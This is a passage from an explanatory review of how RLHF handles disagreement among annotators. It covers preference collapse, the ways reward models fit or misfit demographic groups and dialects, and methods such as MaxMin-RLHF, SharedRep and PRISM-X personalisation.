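|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% of the time | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The trained policy reproduces the annotators' split only if the reference policy is even and β = 1. When β is large, the penalty is strong, so the reference policy matters more than the annotators and the majority's answer can stay rare. The policy gives the majority's answer nearly every time if β is small, almost regardless of the reference policy. Values as low as 0.1 are realistic, since Guo and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main DPO experiments and repeated some of them with 0.01.

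These figures describe the end of training. If training stops early, the policy will be somewhere between the reference policy and the optimum. Narrow majorities produce small reward gaps, so training will probably be slow on the same prompts where the final policy would exaggerate the majority most. Stopping early therefore gives the minority some protection, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove it.

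### Preference collapse and a way to prevent it

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it preference collapse when the policy virtually ignores a minority's preference. They emphasise the influence of the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never gives one of two answers, training will not make that answer common unless the reward gap is large relative to β, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

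To see how common this is, they took pairs of answers to the same prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under the reference policy. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suggest length may be a cause. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so longer answers are generally much less probable.

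This makes the result weaker evidence of collapse than it seems. Any particular long answer is improbable, but there are many ways to word one, so long answers as a group may still be common. Researchers would have to count how often a policy gives each kind of answer to find out whether it neglects the minority.

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a training objective that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They call this preference matching, and define it as giving each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). By solving a differential equation, they show that the KL penalty must be replaced with a term equivalent to

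maximise over π: E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The second term rewards the policy for giving improbable answers, which keeps it from concentrating on one. In the 60/40 example, the best policy gives the majority's answer exactly 60% of the time, regardless of the reference policy.

The method worked badly on real text at first. Most possible sequences of tokens are meaningless, and the new objective has no reference policy to exclude them. Perplexity is low for natural text, but one small model scored 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary penalty for answers that are very improbable under the reference policy and used the matching term for the rest.

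The measure of success was the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's relative preferences over pairs of answers. The revised method lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of about 29% and 41%. The text was slightly less natural, as measured by perplexity, and OPT's answers were about twice as long.

Even after the improvement, Llama 2 was far from matching the reward model. A policy that always chose the same one of two answers that the reward model scored equally would have a divergence of only 0.69. The measure also compares the policy with a reward model rather than with people, so it can't detect preferences that the reward model failed to capture.

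Preference matching can also misrepresent how many people want each kind of answer, because it weights individual texts. Suppose 60% of people prefer a concise explanation and 40% a verbose one, but there is one way to word the concise explanation and three equally good ways to word the verbose one. Preference matching gives the concise wording a weight of 1.5 and each verbose wording a weight of 1, so the policy is concise only a third of the time. Developers would need to group answers by meaning before matching each group's share to people's preferences.

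### Collapse caused by the training algorithm

A policy can collapse even when its reward explicitly favours reproducing people's disagreements. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in many countries answered. The model had to respond as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. An answer earned more reward if it was popular in that country and less if it matched the model's other answers in the group. The average reward is highest when the distribution of the model's answers matches the country's.

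With two samples per question, GRPO cancels the penalty for repetition. If the two answers match, both get the same penalty, and subtracting the group's average reward removes it. Only the reward for popularity remains, so the model learns to give the most popular answer.

Training raised the squared error between the model's answers and the country's from 0.20 to 0.49 on questions the model had not seen. For 97% of test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. Using groups of four or eight samples reduced the error to 0.18, only slightly below its level before training. Gao and colleagues corrected the method by crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, which lowered the error to 0.08 with two samples.

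The experiment used no KL penalty, and its reward came from survey results instead of a model trained on comparisons, so it was not ordinary RLHF. It still shows that a developer who designs a reward to preserve disagreement also has to check that the training algorithm follows that reward.

### When everyone should get the majority's answer

For many prompts, users need near-certainty. If 60% of annotators choose the correct date of a battle and 40% misremember it, a policy that matched their choices would give the wrong date 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want preference matching only for prompts where no single answer is correct.

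Even on matters of taste, matching the annotators' shares lowers average satisfaction. In the 80/20 example, a policy that always gives the higher-scored answer satisfies group A on every prompt and group B on 70% of them, for an average of 94%. If the policy instead matched the shares on disputed prompts, B's figure would rise to 76%, but A's would fall to 94% and the average to about 90%. B would gain only the occasional answer it wanted, at random, because the policy still couldn't tailor its answers to a user's group.

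Matching makes more sense when someone wants to know how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that simulates customers should reproduce that split, while one that advises the chain would do better to report it than to recommend one dish at random.

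The case for always giving the majority's answer is weakest when the minority has much more at stake, as the low-income students did with the Pell Grant. It also depends on having identified the majority correctly. If 55% of a population prefer one of two answers, there is a 26% chance that at least six of ten randomly chosen annotators will prefer the other. A reward model that learned from those ten alone would score the minority's answer higher, and a weak KL penalty would make the policy give that answer nearly every time. Reward models also learn from similar prompts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

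Developers normally set a single β for all prompts. Pooled scores don't distinguish mistakes from real disagreement, so no value of β makes the policy strongly favor the majority's answer where 40% of annotators were mistaken and also balance its answers where that 40% wanted something different.

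## Which groups' views trained models reflect

Narrow recruitment, pooled scores and policy training can each leave a model closer to some groups' views than to others'. Researchers measure these gaps by comparing models with records of what people in each group think.

### Reward models and opinion polls

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Pew recorded respondents' age, income, religion and other traits, so Elle could compare each model with 60 demographic groups. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four options from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen".

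A reward model doesn't choose an option, but it can score each one as an answer to the question. Elle turned the scores into shares, as if the model were a population:

share of option c = exp(r(q, c)) / sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all options c′

The next step was to measure how well these shares fit a group's answers:

fit = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two distributions / largest possible distance)

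When the options have a natural order, the distance is the least movement along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group chose "definitely happen" and the model put all its probability on "probably happen", the fit would be 0.67, because the answers are one step apart out of a possible three. Elle applied the same method to PRISM, using a distance measure that ignores order.

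The fit depended most on the choice of model. On PRISM, the fit with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. But on the Pew questions, the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models fitted less formally educated people from the American South best. They also tended to fit people with incomes under $30,000 better than people with extreme political ideologies or members of certain religious groups.

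The ranking of groups by how well models fit them was very consistent across models for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), less so for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and hardly at all for citizenship (0.05). The citizenship figure is weak evidence either way. If the only groups are citizens and non-citizens, two models' rankings can only be identical (1) or reversed (−1). The average across all pairs of seven models is 0.05 when five fit one group better and two fit the other better.

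Elle also gave the reward models instructions about whose opinion to reflect, such as to answer as a woman. The effects were small, and in most cases the models matched the target group's opinions better without the instruction. Developers therefore can't solve the problem of hidden context just by describing the user in the prompt, because a reward model also has to learn how that description should change its scores.

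### What a good fit can hide

The fit depends on both which opinions a model favours and how far apart its scores are. Suppose that 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A reward model that gives all four options the same score has a fit of 0.83. A model that ranks the options in the group's order, but with very wide gaps between scores, puts nearly all its weight on the first option and has a fit of only 0.67. The measure used for PRISM has the same weakness, which may explain part of the large difference between models.

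This weakness can also produce the same ranking of groups for different models, even when the models favour no group. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split almost evenly over whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) or treat everyone equally. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A reward model that scored both positions equally would have a fit of 0.85 with East Malaysians and 0.77 with Malays, only because East Malaysians are closer to an even split. It would fit the country as a whole almost perfectly. If people with extreme ideologies give more lopsided answers, the same effect could explain why Elle's models fitted them poorly.

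Policy training depends on both how a reward model orders answers and the size of the gaps between their scores. Elle argues that it depends only on the order, and that the ranking of groups therefore matters more than the absolute fit. Even if only the order mattered, this conclusion would not follow, because a ranking of groups is not a ranking of answers.

The results are at best indirect evidence of how accurately reward models capture people's choices between a model's answers. For example, someone who expects a robot to take her job may still want a chatbot to present both sides. The seven reward models also date from about 2023. Three come from one project, OpenAssistant, so the models' agreement may partly reflect shared training data.

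### Language models before and after human feedback

An earlier study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), found a different tilt. They built the set of Pew questions that Elle later used, and measured the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each option on 1,498 questions. On most topics, the models' opinions differed from the American public's by about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions differ on climate change.

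Models tuned on human feedback matched the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people more closely than models that had only learned to predict text did. The table compares how closely two OpenAI models match the views of people with different ideologies.

| | davinci (text prediction only) | text-davinci-003 (reinforcement learning from feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
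| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model matched every group's views less closely, but the decline was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. Preference collapse would produce a general decline like this. For example, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, and a model that nearly always gives one answer matches any divided group poorly. The unequal decline is evidence of a political tilt, but it doesn't prove that feedback caused the tilt, because the companies published incomplete descriptions of their training and the two models may differ in other ways.

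Santurkar and colleagues also found that models' leanings varied by subject, with even generally liberal models expressing conservative views on religion. All nine models poorly represented the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's views, but did not remove these gaps.

These results may differ from Elle's partly because of the measure. A model with a flat distribution of answers fits groups whose members disagree with each other, while a model that strongly favours one answer fits groups that mostly share that answer. The results may therefore differ even if the models favour the same opinions.

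These studies of old models can't establish how current ones treat each group. More recently, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 language models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, although their 41% figure does not show how many people the models suit. Neither they nor Santurkar and colleagues directly tested whether people benefit from the models, and a model can share someone's opinions but still give them unhelpful answers.

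### Prompts in African American Language

Reward models' accuracy can also depend on how people write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 non-programming comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and translated each prompt and both answers from mainstream English into AAL. The translation used ten grammar rules and ten rules for spelling words as people pronounce them.

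All 17 reward models predicted the preferred answer less accurately in African American Language. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, with drops of one to seven percentage points that were statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored an answer that revealed a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

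This is the most direct evidence here on accuracy across types of prompt, but Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer stayed better after translation and did not ask AAL speakers which they preferred. Speakers who had checked the translation tools on other texts rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from odd spellings. Researchers could estimate how much by adding a similar number of random misspellings to the mainstream English versions.

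A second experiment tested whether the reward models gave lower scores to a text just for being in AAL. With the machine translations, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by an average of between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But with 2,365 pairs where people wrote both versions, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts are more natural, but they are less like a chatbot's answers because most are social media posts with no prompt. The evidence for a general preference against AAL is therefore mixed.

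The models also scored answers in mainstream English above answers in AAL when the prompt was in AAL. This may not be a fault, because users may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English. Misjudging which answer is better is a clearer harm, because it can make a model less useful or less safe whichever dialect users want it to use.

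Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops partly because preference datasets contain little African American Language (AAL), which would be a failure of coverage. They also note that Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found that preference training affects several global varieties of English unequally, so the problem may not be limited to AAL.

### Answers in different styles

A reward model might serve people with different tastes if they said what they wanted. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this on newer models with a benchmark of 1,097 tasks, each with four answers that differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that made that answer the most suitable. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

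This design exposes reward models that favour the same kind of answer whatever the prompt. A model that always preferred formal answers would be right only when the prompt called for the more formal answer, so it would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four answers 25% of the time. The best of the 24 models tested got 70% of pairs right. A model could reach 70% by following the prompt on 40% of pairs and always favouring the same answer on the other 60%. No model picked the best of four answers more than half the time.

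Larger models didn't solve the problem. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 picked the best answer 49.3% of the time, about as often as the best 8-billion-parameter reward model (49.2%). Its rankings were also much less stable. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing what it asked for, the small model ranked the answers in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the large one.

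The benchmark measures accuracy across types of prompt, not groups of people. Language models wrote all the answers and the final prompts, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks. But unlike in the 80/20 example, each prompt describes what the user needs, so one reward model could in principle get every comparison right. The uneven accuracy therefore suggests a cause other than disagreement, and people with unusual tastes may get worse answers even when they state their preferences.

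### What reward models keep from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and the reward model may inherit that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

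Researchers used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as freedom and success) or communion (such as love and family). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. In the top ten answers, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

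To separate the effects of pretraining and preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training but never closed. In further tests with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove it. Even that many weren't enough to largely remove the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma.

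One likely reason is that many comparisons don't test the original leaning, just as comparing two secular condolences doesn't show whether people want a religious one. Collecting more comparisons helps if some of them include the relevant difference, and choosing varied answers to compare should reduce the number needed. Pretraining also affects the policy directly, through the reference policy.

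Where the starting model determines the scores, annotators from every group have less influence than the size of the dataset suggests. The experiment does not show which groups gain or lose influence, because it measured words associated with values and did not compare the scores with anyone's preferences. It was also a narrow test because it used only one-word answers.

Pretraining may not cause every difference between groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that davinci fit liberals' and conservatives' views almost equally well, but text-davinci-003 showed a clear gap. Later training may therefore have introduced or increased the political tilt. Comparing Elle's seven reward models can't separate the effect of the starting model from that of the preference data, because the models differ in both.

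### Changing who rates the answers

The clearest way to test whether annotators cause a gap is to change only the annotators. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, so participants saw some offensive ones.

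Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than White participants. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they most likely describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating. People within each group also disagreed considerably. Their agreement scores for toxicity were between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

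The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models separately on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

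All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of annotators affected the models. For toxicity, this effect was small compared with the benefit of training on everyone's ratings, which reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. This gives some support to pooling ratings. For emotional awareness, the differences between groups were larger relative to the benefit, because training on everyone's ratings produced a gain of only 8.3 points.

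The experiment tests whether a group's ratings influence the model and shows why it matters which groups are included, but it does not measure whether those groups benefit. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against human experts' and found 85% agreement, but both sets of scores may reflect a view of emotional awareness that some groups reject. GPT-4o-mini might give a model trained on Black participants' ratings a lower score for emotional awareness even if Black users found it more emotionally aware. Researchers could check this by asking members of each group to compare the models without knowing whose ratings had trained them.

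### How the handling of ratings affects the result

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining several people's ratings of the same answer. They report the following reductions in toxicity relative to untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| The average rating | 22.9 points |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 points |
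| One person's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. But the methods probably also differed in how much data they kept. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so requiring unanimity would leave about 260 of the 1,761 answers, while using every rating gives the model 5,475 to learn from.

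Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. An average of about three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and preserves more detail than a majority vote. These advantages would help even if everyone had the same values and their ratings differed only by chance. The results are therefore a good reason to keep individual ratings or average them, but weak evidence that doing so helps minorities.

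The rating scale had a smaller effect. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, three-point ratings by 22.5, and yes-or-no ratings by 19.8. The yes-or-no version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as a coarser scale.

The choice of training algorithm made a larger difference than whether the ratings came from men or women. When Ali and colleagues trained models to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by 2.0. That 13.9-point gap is about four times the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

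## What is gained by modelling groups or individuals separately

If pooling preferences discards much of what people want, modelling them separately should serve people much better. Developers can fit a separate reward model to each group but train a single policy that has to balance the groups, or they can let the policy itself vary between users. In the 80/20 example, no single policy can please both groups on a disputed prompt, however well the developer understands them, but two policies could give each group its preferred answer every time.

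### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a single policy for whichever group is worst off. Their method needs to know which annotator made each comparison, but not which group the annotator belongs to. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together.
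3. Refit each reward model, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the policy. At each step, estimate the average reward that each group gets from the current policy, find the group with the lowest, and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

The objective in the last step is

maximise over π: min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

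In the 80/20 example with a weak KL penalty, such a policy would split the disputed prompts evenly, so each group would get its preferred answer 85% of the time, instead of 100% for A and 70% for B. A developer who knows the groups' preferences can share the loss between them differently, but can't remove it.

The majority's loss can disappear if the groups care about different things. In one experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced short, positive ones. The majority lost little because it didn't care about length.

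### How accuracy depends on a group's size

Chakraborty and colleagues also had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences. They fitted a single reward model to everyone's comparisons and varied the ratio between the groups.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
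| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy has occurred by the time one group is twice as large as the other. At that point the reward model predicts the minority's choices no better than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8%, but they weight both groups equally. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy is about 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1. A developer who tested the reward model on data with the same mix as the training data would therefore not notice the problem.

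They then trained policies from Tulu2-7B, an open language model, on three such pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with the untrained model's answers, applying each group's preferences in turn. These are the win rates averaged over the three pairs:

| Training | Group that is larger in the unequal mixes | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
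| Single reward model, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward model, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

With a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, pooled training left the minority slightly worse off than no preference training. MaxMin did about 12 points better for that group. However, its reward models were apparently trained on data from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fair comparison is with the single reward model trained at 1:1. MaxMin leads that model by about four points for one group and one point for the other, and with only 50 prompts, differences of that size could be chance.

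### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin uses the worst-off group's reward model to guide the policy, and that model may have the least data. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the group, its reward model is trained on only 100. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. MaxMin's reviews suited the minority less and less as its share of the data shrank, and the minority came close to parity with the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the data.

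Their remedy assumes that groups have some tastes in common. They write the reward for group g as

r_g(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_g

Here φ(x, y) is a long list of features that a language model computes from the prompt and answer. The matrix B, which is fitted to everyone's comparisons, condenses these into a small number K of broader traits, which might correspond to brevity or correctness. Only the weights w_g are specific to the group, so a small group's data has to determine K numbers instead of a whole reward model.

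Mukherjee and colleagues claim to prove that the error for every group then shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This can't be true in general, because the weights of a group that made no comparisons would be undetermined. The advantage is more modest, in that much less has to be estimated from the same few comparisons.

They tested the method on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue, in which the model answers one prompt. For the reviews, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted short, positive text. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted elaborate, step-by-step explanations. The table shows how each method scored on these two tasks by the minority's standards.

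| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A MaxMin policy trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and about 0.41 on mathematics. Sharing traits helped the smallest minorities on both tasks, but on mathematics it did worse than MaxMin once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. The runs seem to vary a good deal by chance, because MaxMin did worse with 5% minority data than with 1%, and more data should not have made it worse.

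*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off. A pooled reward model has plenty of data but learns the wrong preferences for anyone unusual, while a separate model learns the right preferences but from little data. Shared traits are a compromise, and the mathematics results are consistent with the compromise no longer helping once a group has enough data of its own. The paper also shows how to add a new user, who can reuse the shared traits and needs to supply only enough comparisons to fit their own weights.

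### Rewards without a common zero

MaxMin also requires knowing which group's reward is lowest. More data can't settle this, because comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an additive constant.

Suppose that group A scores two answers at 2 and 0, and group B scores them at 0 and 1. A policy that maximizes the lower of the two groups' average rewards should give the first answer a third of the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.67. Adding 5 to both of B's scores changes none of B's predicted choices, but A is now always the worse-off group, so the policy should always give the first answer. If the 5 is added to A's scores instead, the policy should always give the second. Maximizing the average across the groups avoids this problem, because the first answer leads by 0.5 in all three cases.

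Shirali and colleagues generalise this to rules that combine the groups' rewards for an answer into one number. If adding a constant to any group's rewards must leave the ranking of answers unchanged, then under mild conditions the rule must rank answers by a weighted sum of the rewards. That excludes max-min and also multiplying the groups' rewards together, which economists also use to protect the worst off. Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average because any other weights would count some people more than others.

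The proof applies only to rules that use the rewards for the answer being scored. A developer could instead measure each group's reward relative to what that group gets under the reference policy, as the test of benefit does. The constants would then cancel, and max-min would be well defined. But the developer would have to defend this choice of zero, because it gives a group that the reference policy serves badly the same starting point as one that it serves well.

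Averaging rewards across people also assumes that one unit of reward is worth the same to everybody. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of a person's rewards depends on how consistently they choose, so a group of careful annotators will seem to care more than a group of careless ones with the same preferences.

### Groups built to disagree

Chakraborty et al. and Mukherjee et al. invented the groups in their experiments and assigned them different preferences. The experiments show that separate reward models help when such groups exist, but they don't measure how common such groups are.

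*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which 60 simulated raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A third favoured answers of 20–35 words, a third favoured 60–90 words, and a third favoured technical answers of 40–60 words. The raters followed these preferences 80–85% of the time. The researchers' method, PA-RLHF, sorts raters into three clusters by the answers they chose and fits a simple reward model to each.

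In a study by Gopinadh and colleagues, accuracy rose from 46.9% with one pooled reward model to 67.9% with three, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. They attribute the original gap to a majority dominating two minorities, but each of the three groups had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The pooled model is also a weak baseline, since reversing all its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 53.1%. The study did not train a policy, so it can't show whether anyone would have received better answers.

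Real annotators' preferences may overlap much more. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each of 200 people in Community Alignment, predictions of their choices did not become more accurate. But they did not test whether people would notice the difference in a model they were using.

### PRISM-X: asking people to judge their own models

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this on the people whose preferences had trained the models. In September 2025, about two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 of its 1,500 participants, from 52 countries. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

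- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it, with Meta's own preference training.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO on the PRISM participants' comparisons, with no record of who made which.
- **Personalised:** the same model trained on the same comparisons, but with ten extra learned vectors for each user, which go in front of the prompt.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a written description of the user. The description contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier ratings and conversations.

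In the personalised model, each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of vectors from a shared bank, so one person's comparisons can help the model serve similar users. Part of the training loss uses the individual's vectors, and the rest uses a generic set, which the model also applies to people it has no data about.

Each participant held four sets of conversations: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial, and one about their emotional wellbeing, which the original study did not cover. They typed an opening prompt, saw an answer from each of four models, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100, and stating the most they would pay for each per week.

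| | Base | Pooled | Personalised | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opening answers chosen as favourite | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation (base = 1) | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rating compared with base | 0 | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price compared with base | $0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training achieved between two thirds and three quarters of the personalised model's gain in opening choices, ratings and price. The personalised model was rated 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, a statistically significant difference. Its lead in opening choices was borderline significant, and the two were too close to tell apart in the final rankings.

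The prompted model did worst, although it had the most explicit information about the user. Kirk and colleagues found that its shorter answers explained much of this, and they caution that larger models with better-designed prompts would probably do better. When participants were asked which opening answer felt most personalised, they chose their favourite answer in 79% of trials. They also judged the pooled model more personalised than the prompted one, so feeling understood is poor evidence that a model has any information about the person.

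The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. On average, the simulated participants ranked the four models in nearly the right order. But when GPT-4o saw a real person's four conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated people can show which model is better overall, but they don't predict well how individuals differ.

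### Why personalised training gained so little

People may agree more than the theory predicts. Kirk and colleagues expected that training on contradictory preferences would dilute the benefit for each person, but they found no sign of this. Pooling easily captures widely shared tastes, and a taste for longer answers seems to be one of them. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Opening answers averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models and 306 for the base model. That difference alone would predict odds of about 1.25 relative to the base model, while the measured odds were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one.

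Another possibility is that a prompt reveals much about the person who wrote it. Participants wrote their own prompts in both studies, and people with different backgrounds tend to raise different subjects. A pooled model can learn which kinds of answers people like from the subject and phrasing of their prompts, and so adapt to users without identifying them. The pooled model had also trained on earlier prompts from the same participants. If this explains the result, pooling does little harm when people ask different things, but it could still fail people who ask the same thing and want different answers. Researchers could test this by having participants judge answers to one another's prompts.

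Alternatively, the training may have been too weak to find the differences. PRISM has few comparisons per person, and its models had instructions to keep answers under 50 words. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that a model learned much less about values from ordinary candidate answers like these than from deliberately varied ones. Changing preferences are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of how AI should behave still applied.

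The small average difference is also compatible with serious neglect of a minority. The personalised and pooled models together supplied 60.3% of the favourite opening answers, and 53% of those came from the personalised model. Suppose personalisation worked perfectly in the 80/20 example. Both models would give group A the same answers, so its members would choose the personalised model half the time. Group B would choose it on all the disputed prompts and half the others, or 65% of the time. Across both groups, the personalised model would be chosen 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53% of the time.

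A slight benefit to everyone would produce the same number. To tell these cases apart, researchers could check whether participants who preferred the personalised model in one conversation also preferred it in the other three. They could also give some participants a model with someone else's vectors. The personalised model differs from the pooled one in its training loss as well as in the information it has about the user, so this comparison would show how much of its small lead depends on using the right person's vectors.

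### Fine-tuning and sycophancy

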